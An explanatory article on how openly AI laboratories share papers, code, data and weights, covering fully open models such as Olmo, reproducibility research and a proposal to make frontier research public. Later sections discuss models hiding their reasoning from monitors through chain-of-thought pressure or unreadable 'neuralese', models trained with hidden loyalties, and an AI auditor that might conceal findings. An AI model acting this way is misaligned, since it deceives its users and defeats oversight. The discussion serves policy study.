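# Openness and secrecy in AI laboratories

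## What an AI laboratory can disclose, and to whom

AI laboratories are the companies and institutes that build artificial intelligence models. People disagree about how much of what these laboratories make and know they should let outsiders see, check and reuse. The question matters most for frontier laboratories, which train models at or near the most capable level of their time. Some people want them to publish their papers, code, data, finished models and financial accounts. Others argue that some of this is too dangerous or too valuable to share. A laboratory can decide on each item separately, and each choice helps different people. For example, it can publish a paper but withhold the code, or release a finished model without describing the data used to train it.

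### How laboratories make a model

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple calculating units with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and a large model has billions of weights. Programmers write code that sets the weights automatically by feeding the network examples, measuring its errors and repeatedly adjusting the weights slightly to make the errors smaller. The final weights contain what the model has learned. Anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model and alter it.

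The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of building an AI system. Workers first collect and clean the data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, developers train a model on billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any task. In post-training, developers refine it on smaller, selected datasets and reward the answers they want. Engineers then build the model into a product with a chat window, filters against harmful content and perhaps access to the web. The data, skilled labour and computing power for a leading system together cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

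According to the same experts, progress since January 2025 has come increasingly from post-training and from using more computing power when a model runs, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data. This probably makes algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that make training or running a model cheaper or better, more valuable. These methods are harder to keep from rivals than a data centre is, because employees who change jobs take them along.

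### What there is to publish

Each stage produces something that a laboratory could release. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) lists 17 components of a model release and sorts them into three classes. Class III is the minimum, Class II adds the working code, and Class I adds the data and the research record.

| What the laboratory publishes | What it lets a reader do | Class |
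|---|---|---|
| Model architecture (the code that defines the network's structure) | Study the design and build an untrained copy | III |
| Final weights | Run the model on one's own hardware and change it | III |
| Technical report, evaluation results, model card, data card | Learn what the developer claims about performance, intended uses, risks and the make-up of the data | III |
| Sample outputs (optional) | Form a quick impression without running anything | III |
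| Training code | Follow the learning procedure and repeat it on other data | II |
| Inference code (the code that runs the finished model) | Run the model as the developer ran it for the published scores | II |
| Evaluation code and evaluation data | Repeat the developer's tests, and look for faults in the tests | II |
| Research paper | Understand the method and the reasoning behind it | I |
| Training datasets and the code that prepared them | See what the model learned from, trace a bias to its origin, repeat the training from the start | I |
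| Intermediate weights and training logs | Follow how the model changed during training | I |

The table leaves out supporting software tools, descriptive metadata and a file that lists the contents and licences of the release.

Disclosing one part of a model does not substitute for disclosing another. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the laboratory releases anything else. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code, intermediate versions and documentation. White and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most releases stopped at the architecture and the final weights. Someone who downloads the weights can question the model at length but needs the training data to know whether it included the questions from a well-known test. Someone who has only the paper knows how the method works but has no model to run.

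White and colleagues distinguish two terms that others mix. "Completeness" is how much a developer releases, and "openness" is whether the licence lets people use it freely. A release cannot reach a class if any component required for that class has a restrictive licence, and if the component is required for Class III, the lowest class, the release gets no class at all. Under this rule, BLOOM, a language model from a grassroots research project, does not count as open because its licence forbids certain uses. Meta's Llama models don't either, because their licence requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to negotiate separate terms. The rule is clear, but it treats a developer who restricts use to prevent harm the same as one who restricts it to hold off large competitors.

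The scheme has other limits, several of which White and colleagues concede. Developers classify their own releases, and the class does not indicate whether a model is safe. Much training data is under copyright, and laboratories often have no right to license it to others, so Class I accepts data under any licence or none. Even a complete release does not provide the resources needed to reproduce a model. Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) point out in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* that few organisations can afford the resources to develop a highly capable model, so public code and knowledge are not enough by themselves to let others reproduce one.

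A laboratory also holds information that is not part of any model release. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness*, a 2026 law review article, add system prompts and operational records to the list of what a laboratory can disclose. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the operator attaches to whatever the user types. It can change a model's behaviour sharply without any change to the weights. Within days of xAI telling its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler". Because xAI publishes Grok's prompts, outsiders can look for the cause of such an episode in the wording. Operational records include usage logs and audit trails, which show how a system behaves with real users. Nobel and colleagues observe that traditional frameworks for software openness rarely, if ever, cover such records, and that without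 them even a system with public code and weights can remain opaque in daily use. An incident report, in which a laboratory explains a failure or a case of misuse, can show outsiders part of this record. A laboratory can also disclose its plans and financial accounts, which show what it intends to build and who pays for it.

### Technical and strategic information

*Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) is an opinion piece for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. It distinguishes technical information, which includes papers, data, and source code, from strategic information, such as a laboratory's goals, forecasts, timelines, and the membership of its ethics board. Krakovna adopts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that openness about strategy is likely to be good in both the short and the long run, while openness about technique is good at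 first but may do harm later by intensifying a race between developers.

On the technical side, Krakovna thought papers and data were more useful to research than code, and less dangerous, because a program is hard to rebuild from its description when the settings need long tuning and machines differ. She thought a laboratory could also split its code, publishing the part that defines a system's goals and withholding the part that makes the system good at achieving them. The public could then check the goals without gaining the means to build the system.

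She wrote in August 2016, before OpenAI changed course on openness, and parts of her argument are now dated. Her list does not include weights. She worried that anyone with enough computing power could run the code and that nobody could easily shut it down, a worry that now applies above all to weights. Splitting the code is also harder to imagine now, because developers shape much of a model's behaviour by rewarding answers that human raters prefer, and no short passage of code sets out the result. The distinction between technique and strategy holds up better, though some documents contain both. A test result shows the public how capable a model is, but it also shows rivals what is achievable. A good incident report may have to explain the trick that caused the harm.

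### Who receives the information

Information that a laboratory publishes is available to customers and university researchers, but also to rival laboratories, criminals and foreign intelligence services. A laboratory that wants to help only some of these groups needs to share the information with them directly instead of publishing it.

The public usually gets structured access, in which people use a model through a controlled online service and never receive a copy. Paris and colleagues stress that this does not give users the same guarantees as a download. A person who runs the model on their own computer depends on no provider and keeps their data private. Structured access also lets the laboratory keep control that it would lose by releasing the model. White and colleagues count the developer's inability to withdraw access or monitor use among the distinctive properties of models with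 public weights.

Rival laboratories gain most from disclosures about methods. They already have chips, data and staff, so a page on a training technique may be very useful to them but useless to the public. Krakovna wanted the leading companies to agree on guidelines for what to share, but admitted that it is hard to verify how much a company shares.

A laboratory can show selected evaluators material that it withholds from the public. According to Nobel and colleagues, OpenAI has given a few research institutes, including the UK government's AI Safety Institute, access to model weights under strict control. This protects the material, but nobody else can repeat the evaluators' work, so the public has to trust both the evaluators and the laboratory's choice of them.

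Governments want evidence to base rules on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may bring in useless or harmful measures, while waiting for proof may leave society exposed. Laboratories could help governments get evidence sooner by sharing test results, incident reports and internal forecasts. Training code would be less useful to most ministries, because few of their staff can read it.

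### The scientific norm of sharing

Scientists have long treated publication as a duty. In *The Normative Structure of Science*, Merton (1942) named common ownership of findings as one of four norms that make up the ethos of modern science. He reasoned that discoveries grow out of collaboration, past and present, and so belong to the community. The discoverer keeps only a claim to recognition, and has to publish to get it. Merton called secrecy the antithesis of this norm. He gave the example of Henry Cavendish, whom people admired for his talent but faintly disapproved of for keeping important discoveries to himself.

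The norm may also help prevent fraud. Merton attributed the rarity of fraud in science to the fact that fellow experts can check results, and he saw no satisfactory evidence that scientists were unusually honest. If he was right, a laboratory that announces a result but withholds the means of checking it loses that protection.

Merton called the norm incompatible with treating technology as private property, and cited an 1897 American court decision that allowed an inventor to withhold his knowledge from the public. Later sociologists described counter-norms, including one for secrecy. In *Counter Norms*, a university lecture, Mallick explains that scientists protect their newest findings to secure priority in publishing, patents or applications. Both sets of norms operate in an AI company, where researchers want recognition from their peers and investors want a return.

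### Four reasons for secrecy

The argument from misuse begins with dual-use research, which people do for good ends but whose results others could use to cause serious harm. General-purpose AI is an unusually broad case. A system that writes working code can also help to create malware, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, and one that summarises scientific papers might help someone plan an attack. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) supplied the general term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The information may be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or just an idea, because a capable developer who learns that something is possible can often work out the rest. That weakens Krakovna's case for treating papers as fairly safe. Bostrom adds that merely drawing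 attention to an idea can do damage, because it spares an attacker the search through countless options. Clumsy suppression can also backfire, since an adversary who notices it will infer that the secret is worth having. Bostrom set out to catalogue these hazards and did not weigh them against the benefits of knowledge, so his paper cannot settle what a laboratory should publish.

Laboratories can race unsafely even if none of them has bad intentions. If they publish their methods, followers catch up faster, and a leader with close rivals has less time to spend on safety. Krakovna had this long-run harm in mind when she separated technique from strategy.

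The national-security argument for secrecy concerns rival states. Bostrom observes that enemies obtain information from military research through spies and leaks, so a country may end up facing its own inventions in war. Nobel and colleagues see a similar danger in AI, where openness can save adversaries years of work and billions of dollars. But secrecy may not be enough to preserve a lead. Bostrom raises the possibility that leaks increase as the lead grows, in which case a country that advances faster may only speed up both sides.

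The most obvious reason for secrecy is commercial advantage. A company can charge for a model only as long as customers cannot get the same thing free elsewhere. Nobel and colleagues cite the French company Mistral, which released the weights of its Mistral 7B model but would not describe the training data, "due to the highly competitive nature of the field". Disclosing training data can also lead to lawsuits, and Nobel and colleagues point to the many copyright suits against OpenAI as an example.

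In practice these reasons overlap. Suppose a laboratory trains a strong model, sells access to it online and keeps the weights private. Fraudsters cannot retrain the model for fraud, rivals cannot build on it, a foreign government would have to steal it, and customers have to pay to use it. This decision serves all four reasons, so the laboratory can cite whichever sounds best. Nobel and colleagues give both competitive edge and fear of misuse as motives for closed weights, but they do not say how much each counts, which is hard to judge from outside. Mistral's motive for withholding its data is clearer. The weights were already public, so withholding the data could do little to stop misuse of that model, and the company gave competition as its reason.

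## Laboratories that publish their whole development process

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, publishes the weights, data, code and training records of its Olmo language models. Before Olmo, BigScience, a collaboration of volunteer researchers, built BLOOM in public in 2022. In 2023 EleutherAI, another grassroots group, released Pythia, a family of models in several sizes with copies saved throughout training. Researchers have relied on those copies to study how models memorise text and acquire abilities, as Ai2 acknowledges in *Introducing Olmicro* (2026).

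Ai2's own series began with models of 1 and 7 billion weights. The paper *OLMo* (2024) contrasts them with most earlier releases, which consisted of weights and the code for running them. Ai2 added the training data, the training and evaluation code, intermediate versions and logs. A second generation, described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), reached 32 billion weights. Olmo 3 followed in November 2025, and an improved version, Olmo 3.1, came out a month later.

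### Olmo 3 from plan to release

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) use "model flow" to mean everything that goes into a model, from the first dataset to the last saved copy. They began with small models because testing every idea on a large one would cost too much. But small models do no better than guessing on hard tests, so an improvement in the data may not show up in their scores. The team therefore collected 23,000 test scores from 70 outside models, grouped the tests that ranked models alike, and looked for measures that show progress early. One such measure is how well a model predicts the text of the right answer, even if it would not yet choose that answer. Ai2 published the resulting test suite, so outsiders can examine both its decisions and the tests behind them.

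Ai2 trained the 32-billion-weight base model in three stages. The first used about 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, academic papers and code. Ai2 published this mix and the pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens it came from, so others can make a different selection and compare the results. The second stage used 100 billion tokens with a larger share of mathematics, code and question answering. The third used another 100 billion, including long scientific documents, and trained the model to handle about 65,000 tokens at once. Ai2 made smaller samples of the first two datasets for researchers without a large computing cluster.

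Ai2 then turned the base model into several products through post-training. It trained Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before answering, first on worked examples, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally on problems, with rewards for good solutions. Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly, had the same kinds of training. For a third variant, RL-Zero, Ai2 skipped the first two steps so that researchers could see how the base model's data affects learning from rewards. Ai2 released the datasets for each step, along with the code, logs and saved copies of the weights.

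Ettinger and colleagues also report that about 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the first 32-billion-weight Think model, on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, that comes to $2.75 million. The team spent about 47 days on the base model and nine on post-training. These figures include restarts after crashes and at least a day of reward training lost to instability, whereas many developers quote only the cost of a successful run.

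In its *Research principles*, Ai2 promises access to its data, code and documentation through "permissive licenses", which let people reuse material with few conditions. Under the rule of White and colleagues, a permissive licence matters as much as the release itself, and BLOOM failed on this point. But these licences cannot cover the copyright in web pages that other people wrote.

OpenAI disclosed less about gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. GeekWire reported that the company described the architecture in detail but said only that the training data focused on science and technical subjects, coding and general knowledge.

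### Marin and Apertus

Two other projects publish data, code and weights together. Marin, based at Stanford, runs its experiments in public, so outsiders can follow ideas that the team tries and drops. A report written after a successful run may leave these out. The Swiss AI Initiative built Apertus to cover a great many languages and respect the legal limits on training data.

Ettinger and colleagues used Ai2's tests to evaluate base models from both projects. The table gives each model's average score out of 100. For comparison, it includes K2-V2, a fully open model from the LLM360 project, and Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

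| Base model | Weights (billions) | Mathematics | Code | Science, multiple choice | General question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 32 | 61.9 | 39.7 | 74.5 | 79.8 |
| Marin | 32 | 49.3 | 30.8 | 75.9 | 80.3 |
| Apertus | 70 | 39.7 | 23.3 | 70.0 | 75.0 |
| K2-V2 | 70 | 72.9 | 38.4 | 75.7 | 75.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 64.7 | 48.3 | 82.2 | 68.5 |

Ai2 calls Olmo 3 the strongest collection of fully open base models. Olmo 3 does score higher than Marin and Apertus in mathematics and code, but Marin is slightly ahead in the other two columns, and K2-V2 is well ahead in mathematics. K2-V2 has more than twice as many weights, and its scores come from a version uploaded after Olmo 3 appeared. Ai2 also designed the tests and used them to guide Olmo's development, which could favor its own model. However, it held back four other tests until after the release, and Olmo 3 beat Marin and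 Apertus on all of them. Apertus's low scores are little evidence of its quality in the languages its makers built it for.

### Tracing a behaviour to the training data

A fully open release lets outsiders investigate why a model behaves as it does. *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (Ai2, 2026) describes how Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty tried to find the source of a model's social reasoning, its ability to interpret people's feelings, beliefs and intentions. They used influence functions, which estimate how much a single training document shaped a model's answer to a particular question. Olmo 3's training data contains about 1.26 billion documents, too many to examine individually, so they sampled about 5.68 million across 576 categories. They estimated each sampled document's influence on four tests, two of reasoning and two of factual knowledge, and combined the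 estimates by category.

Olmo's answers on the social reasoning test depended unusually heavily on stories, customer-support exchanges and other writing full of dialogue, while its answers on the other tests depended more on technical and scientific prose. Influence scores are only estimates, so the pair checked this result by making the model "unlearn" the most influential documents in the literature category. Its social reasoning score fell further than when they removed random documents from the same category. This is better evidence than the influence scores alone, though unlearning only approximates training the model without those documents.

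Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, found that training Olmo on pairs of better and worse answers had improved it in general but had also made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, for example when a user presented them as fiction. According to Ai2, the researchers traced part of the change to individual pairs in which the preferred answer complied with such a request and the rejected one did not. They could then alter those pairs and measure the effect. Their method also showed that Olmo had become more willing to write stories about characters whose flatulence kills the fish in a pond, a change nobody would have thought to test for.

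With the weights alone, Goodfire could not have found the examples responsible, and it could have compared the model's answers before and after only if Ai2 had saved both versions. In *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), Ai2 lists other studies for which it considers a fully open model essential. Researchers at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins examined demographic bias in clinical uses, and whether a model's stated knowledge cutoff matches the information it relies on. Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's data and saved copies of the model to show that paraphrased test questions in the training data can make progress look greater than it is. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin, Northeastern and MD Anderson Cancer Center searched the training text to study how models reason about drug names.

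Ai2 has an interest in presenting its releases as indispensable, and these studies probably varied in how much they needed the training data. Researchers can measure bias in a model's answers without seeing its training data. Ai2's claim is most convincing for the study of paraphrased questions, which required that data.

### What sharing does for research papers

Case studies show that openness can help with checking, but not how often it does. The best evidence on that question concerns ordinary research papers. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used language models to read 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024, and checked the method against hand-labelled papers. Among the papers that reported experiments, the share with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%, and the share with neither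 fell from 29% to 4%.

"Sharing" is defined loosely here. A paper counts as having open code if it mentions a link, even if the link is broken or the code is incomplete. It counts as having open data if it uses a well-known public dataset, even if its authors released no data themselves. Several conferences introduced checklists for authors to document their experiments, but the improvement had already begun, and Coakley and colleagues found no evidence that the checklists sped it up. They also found no systematic difference between papers with industry authors and purely academic ones, although companies may submit only the work they are happy to share.

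Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%. They did not rerun the experiments. They took two success rates from an earlier study in which Gundersen and colleagues had tried to reproduce published results: 86% for papers with open code and data, and 33% for papers with open data only. Then they multiplied each rate by the share of papers in that group. In 2024, 64% of papers had both and 27% had open data only, which gives

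0.64 × 86% + 0.27 × 33% ≈ 64%.

The remaining 9% used private data and add nothing to the total. The answer equals the share of papers with both code and data only by coincidence.

The two rates come from very few papers. Gundersen and colleagues reproduced six of seven papers with code and data, and five of 15 with data only. If one more of the seven had failed, the first rate would have dropped to 71% and the estimate for 2024 to about 55%. The 95% confidence intervals, which show the true rates reasonably compatible with these results, overlap, running from about 49% to 97% for the first group and from about 15% to 58% for the second. If code made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time.

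The samples support the claim that papers with code are probably easier to reproduce, but not a figure as exact as 64%, which Coakley and colleagues themselves call highly uncertain. Because the calculation applies the same two rates to every year, the estimate must rise whenever more papers share code. Authors who share code may also simply be more careful, in which case forcing everyone else to share would help less than the gap between the two rates suggests.

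Two larger studies, which Coakley and colleagues cite, suggest that published code often fails to run and that a good description is often enough to reproduce a result without it. Collberg and Proebsting could run the code from only 48.3% of 601 computer science papers that had shared it. Raff reproduced 63.4% of 255 papers by writing the programs from scratch. Still, a checker with the original code can look for the cause of a discrepancy instead of guessing which unstated detail differed.

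### Money, performance and rights over data

Apart from misuse, which becomes possible with any released weights, fully open development faces three practical objections.

Training is expensive, and a developer that gives everything away has little left to sell. The $2.75 million for Olmo 3 is far less than the hundreds of millions that a leading system costs, but it excludes salaries and most of the research behind the recipe. When Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in March 2026, its board chair, Bill Hilf, said that the cost of open research on the largest models was "extraordinary". According to GeekWire, the board had to consider whether donors' money was best spent on keeping pace with companies that invest billions. Published results also need support after release. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo, writes in Interconnects' *Transparency and (shifting) priority stacks* that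 he stopped rushing to release results because supporting them takes more time as the number of users grows.

Public and corporate sponsors fund some open development. The US National Science Foundation and Nvidia back a $152 million project at Ai2, which brought a new computing cluster online in 2026. Laboratories can also build models small enough for universities to train. Ai2's Olmicro family, released in November 2026, includes five models of up to 2.7 billion weights and 1,707 copies saved partway through training. Pretraining the smallest model takes about a day on one machine with eight chips, and the largest takes about a week on 16 such machines. A trend line through the four smaller models' scores predicted the largest model's average score to within 0.3 points, so small experiments can forecast the results of somewhat larger ones. The trend may not hold for models hundreds of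 times the size.

The second objection is that open models are too weak to teach researchers much about the systems that matter most. On Ai2's tests, Olmo 3.1 Think beat Qwen 3, an open-weight model of the same size, by 78.1 to 70.9 on a 2025 mathematics competition, but trailed it by 57.5 to 67.3 on difficult science questions. Ai2 compared Olmo only with models that anyone can download, so the results do not show how far it is from the best closed ones. When Lambert left the institute, he wrote in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that Olmo was obviously far from the frontier, even among models of similar size, though he thought it had been influential.

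In September 2026 IFM, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, released K2 Horizon, a family of six models that includes one with 375 billion weights. IFM also published the training data, code and intermediate versions. Its founder, Eric Xing, told Reuters that openness and competitive performance "are not mutually exclusive", according to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*. The release shows that a well-funded institute can be fully open with a model more than ten times Olmo's size. It does not show whether the models match the leading closed ones, and Xing is not a neutral judge of that. A weaker model may be enough to study many questions about how training works, but it will not help a researcher explain a behaviour that appears only in the most capable systems.

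Copyright and personal data pose a harder problem, because money does not remove it. A developer that publishes its training data risks lawsuits and redistributes other people's writing. Ai2 points out that outsiders have already used its open material to investigate how models reuse human-written text. The Apertus team selected its data more strictly. It removed pages whose owners had opted out of crawling by AI companies, even where it held copies from before the opt-out, and it filtered out personal information. This may have reduced performance, but we can't tell from the scores above, since Apertus differs from its rivals in many other ways.

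No filter catches every private detail, and nobody can withdraw a dataset after thousands of people have downloaded it. Coakley and colleagues accept that fully open data is neither realistic nor desirable, and suggest that authors who cannot share their data should have to say why. They see more room for improvement in code, which rarely contains personal details. In 2024, 27% of the papers they examined used open data without sharing the code.

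## A proposal to make all frontier AI research public

Ai2 and the other fully open developers publish by choice. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI's future, wants governments to require something similar of every frontier laboratory. Its proposal, called total research transparency, would make nearly all frontier AI research public immediately but keep the model weights secret.

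The proposal is part of a larger plan in *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario by the AI Futures Project. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development so that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group recommends the plan but does not predict that governments will follow it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, told Rodriguez and Cox in an interview that the plan's first principle is to buy time and its second is total research transparency.

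The group wants each government to be able to check, without relying on trust, that the other is keeping the agreement. It also requires the weights to be safe from foreign intelligence services. The public must still be able to use the best models, because the group thinks people learn more from using a model than from reading test results.

### How the research would become public

The plan separates research from everyday use. Inference datacentres would run only finished models from an approved list, for chatbots, business software and robots. Anyone could send a request, but only verified model output could leave. Research datacentres would hold the chips for experiments and training. Companies would still own and operate them, on shared campuses where American and Chinese auditors and monitoring devices would make sure each company logged its work.

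Three databases would hold the records:

- The opaque internal database would hold the weights, the activations (the numbers a network computes while it runs), some training data and some of the settings used in training. Nobody could look at these directly, not even the company's own researchers.
- The transparent internal database would hold everything else, including code, prompts and the reasoning that AIs write out as they work. Only people inside the security boundary could browse it directly.
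- The public database would record everything that entered or left the research datacentre, including what the company's researchers did there. Anyone could request an item from the transparent internal database, and the item would then appear in the public one.

Members of the public could also buy computing time in the research datacentres and would have the same access as company researchers. They could experiment on a half-trained model, watch its errors fall during training, or ask an AI to search the internal records and write a report.

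AIs that do AI research would run inside the research datacentres under extra controls. AIs that work on dangerous subjects, such as engineered pandemics, would run in the inference datacentres and keep full logs. Guards would carry these logs to the research datacentres for safety researchers to study.

### The limit on outgoing data

The plan caps the data leaving a research datacentre at about 1 megabyte a second. An auction would decide who may use this channel, and everyone would get a free copy of whatever left. The main purpose of the cap is to keep the weights from getting out. If a thief used the whole channel, a 1-terabyte set of weights would take

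1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 1,000,000 bytes per second = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 12 days.

Stealing the weights would take twelve days with the whole channel and more than three years with 1% of it. The cap therefore slows theft without preventing it, and twelve days is short compared with the useful life of a leading model. The risk depends largely on whether anyone would notice. A single buyer who used the whole channel for days would be conspicuous, but several buyers could divide the weights among themselves and hide them in harmless-looking reports. The free public copies might help the thieves, because an accomplice could collect the pieces without buying anything.

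The cap does little to slow the spread of ideas. A 100-kilobyte description of a training method would leave the datacentre in a tenth of a second, so the group expects almost all algorithms to become public immediately. The cap would restrict bulky records more, because the whole channel carries about 86 gigabytes a day. Outsiders would often have to rely on reports written by AIs inside the datacentre instead. Those reports are useful only if those AIs are trustworthy, which is one of the things the public would be trying to find out.

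The cap also doesn't cover the much faster link needed to move finished weights from the research datacentres to the inference datacentres. The security of the weights depends at least as much on that link, and on the inference datacentres, as on the cap.

### Three alternatives

The group compares its proposal with three others. Under filtered transparency, researchers and auditors work inside a secure site, and both governments approve the redacted reports that leave it. But researchers can still go home, taking the ideas they remember with them. Algorithmic security prevents this by keeping researchers and auditors on site and cutting off their communication with the outside. The third alternative is a halt to large-scale AI research, which inspectors could enforce by counting and visiting chips without looking at algorithms.

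| Regime | Who can examine the research | What leaves the research site | Estimated share of algorithms that leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Anyone | Nearly everything except weights, activations and some data | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors on site | Approved reports, finished weights, the researchers themselves | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave | Finished weights | About 14% |
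| Halt to large-scale research | Not applicable | Not applicable | No estimate |

The first figure is below 100% because some progress consists of large datasets, which would stay partly hidden. Other improvements work only with particular hardware or at very large scale, so a small secret project could not easily copy them.

The group calls these estimates very rough and says its members are not security experts. If the figures are about right, filtered transparency already leaks 70% as much as full publication, so a government that accepts filtered transparency gives up only a little more secrecy by accepting full publication. But the figures leave out timing. Publication would give a secret project each new method immediately, whereas getting it through a spy or a researcher's memory might take months. The group would like forecasts that include this delay, which could make filtered transparency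 look considerably better.

The group prefers full publication mainly because it fears bad regulation more than secret projects. It also doubts that anyone could keep algorithms secret from a determined state, and would rather limit the discovery of new algorithms.

### Judging and enforcing safety rules

A safety case is a developer's structured argument that a system is safe enough to train or use. Officials judging one today depend heavily on the developer's own employees, because few others have seen the evidence. Rival companies could check one another's safety cases and would gladly expose recklessness, but they share an interest in avoiding regulation of the whole industry. If the evidence were public, academics and nonprofits could publish their own analyses, and courts could better tell whether a regulator was treating a company fairly.

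Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, supports this argument in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She argues that outsiders often don't know in advance which facts will matter, yet METR had to justify each question it asked companies, and the companies could redact what they had shared. METR could not make requests such as asking for a detailed description of the training process. A friend of hers compared this to inspecting a building's security by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors, instead of asking for the blueprints. Under total research transparency, scientists could investigate anything that looked odd and discuss it with anyone from the first day.

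Cotra also expects enforcement to become simpler. Many AI companies have said that they intend not to put "too much training pressure" on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Heavy training could teach the model to write reasoning that looks good but hides what it is doing. The promise is vague, and multiple companies have reported training on chains of thought by accident. With public records, outsiders could check what a company did and object if it broke the spirit of the rule. Researchers at competing companies would have the expertise and the motive to do so. A company that wanted to cheat would also struggle to predict what thousands of outsiders might look for in its logs.

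However, countries can see the same evidence and still disagree about what to ban. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn welcomes public knowledge of how AI training works but objects that the plan contains no procedure for resolving disagreements between countries. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while people use it. Chinese regulators think it is fine but American regulators want to ban it, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until they agree on a ban. 1a3orn doubts that governments would sign an agreement that relied so much on threats.

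The group replied that it would gladly adopt a better procedure, and that even without one, shared evidence would be an improvement on the present. That is a reasonable defence of publishing the research, but it does little to address 1a3orn's practical worry, since a government has to agree to the deal before anyone benefits.

Regulators might also be unable to keep up. A commenter in the AI Futures Project's online discussion imagined an American agency with 200 staff that hears of a suspicious improvement in an Indian model while also receiving complaints about bias, persuasion and a datacentre that harms fish. By the time the agency acts, European and American companies have copied the technique. The commenter guessed that regulation of this kind could at most halve the speed of algorithmic progress. The difficulty is plausible because publication lets many more people raise an alarm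 without increasing the number of officials who can respond.

The right to buy computing time should increase the number of people working on safety, since most researchers with the relevant skills work outside the frontier companies and cannot study their latest models in depth. The size of the increase would depend on the price, because outsiders would have to pay for their experiments. Keeping activations secret would also hinder this work. Many methods for studying a model's inner workings read activations directly, so researchers would presumably have to send in a program and receive only its results.

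### The reward for secret advances

If an AI company had to publish every better algorithm it found, competitors could use it, and the company would have less reason to look for one. The proposal's main example is "neuralese", a method in which a model reasons in numbers that people cannot read. Today's models write their reasoning in words, and many researchers think it would be a shame to lose that readability. Each company still has a reason to explore neuralese, in case a competitor does so first. If all research were public, a company could see that nobody was seriously pursuing neuralese, and would know that it had to share any gain from pursuing it.

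For now, outsiders depend on what companies tell them. Cotra reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta told METR that they did not use such designs. Under filtered transparency, auditors could check that claim. But a company could still profit from research into neuralese, and might try to persuade the government that it was less dangerous than it sounded.

Publication may not remove the reward entirely. Commenters on the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that the first company to use a method keeps a head start. They also suggested that companies would turn to research that only they could use because it needed their own data or hardware. Séb Krier, who works for an AI laboratory, argued that compulsory disclosure would discourage companies from finding the remaining algorithmic improvements. The group quotes his critique at length in *Our response to Séb Krier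 on Plan A* (2026). It agrees that disclosure would have this effect, but calls it "a feature, not a bug". It would rather have progress come from adding chips, because governments can count chips and switch them off, while nobody can take back an algorithm once it is known.

Publication could also speed up progress. Another commenter observed that researchers have usually advanced AI by giving their discoveries away. Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it. Requiring publication would make each discovery less profitable, but it would also let everyone build on it. Researchers have built formal models of such races, but neither side has measured which effect would be larger. The question matters less in the group's plan, because governments would limit algorithmic progress directly and the weaker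 incentive would only be a backup. A country that required publication without those limits could end up with faster progress.

### Hidden loyalties

A company could train a model to secretly serve the company's interests, or a government's, while appearing to serve its users. If armies, ministries and businesses came to depend on such a model, whoever controlled the hidden loyalty would have great power. The company could conceal the loyalty without lying, by declining to publish how it trained the model. A government could also order a company, in the name of national security, to add such a loyalty.

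Under total research transparency, American and Chinese monitors would track every step of a model's training, and outsiders could follow the records. The group thinks this would almost eliminate the threat, unless the two governments agreed to deceive everyone else. Filtered transparency offers less protection because American auditors might be too busy to notice a political bias, or might share it, and their Chinese colleagues might not care.

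The claim is too strong, because a model can get a hidden loyalty from its training data. Goodfire's researchers could explain an unwanted change in Olmo only because they could read the individual examples that caused it. In the discussion below *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a member of the AI Futures Project conceded that most training data would be in the opaque database, where only AIs could audit it fully. An AI auditor with a hidden loyalty might not report what it found.

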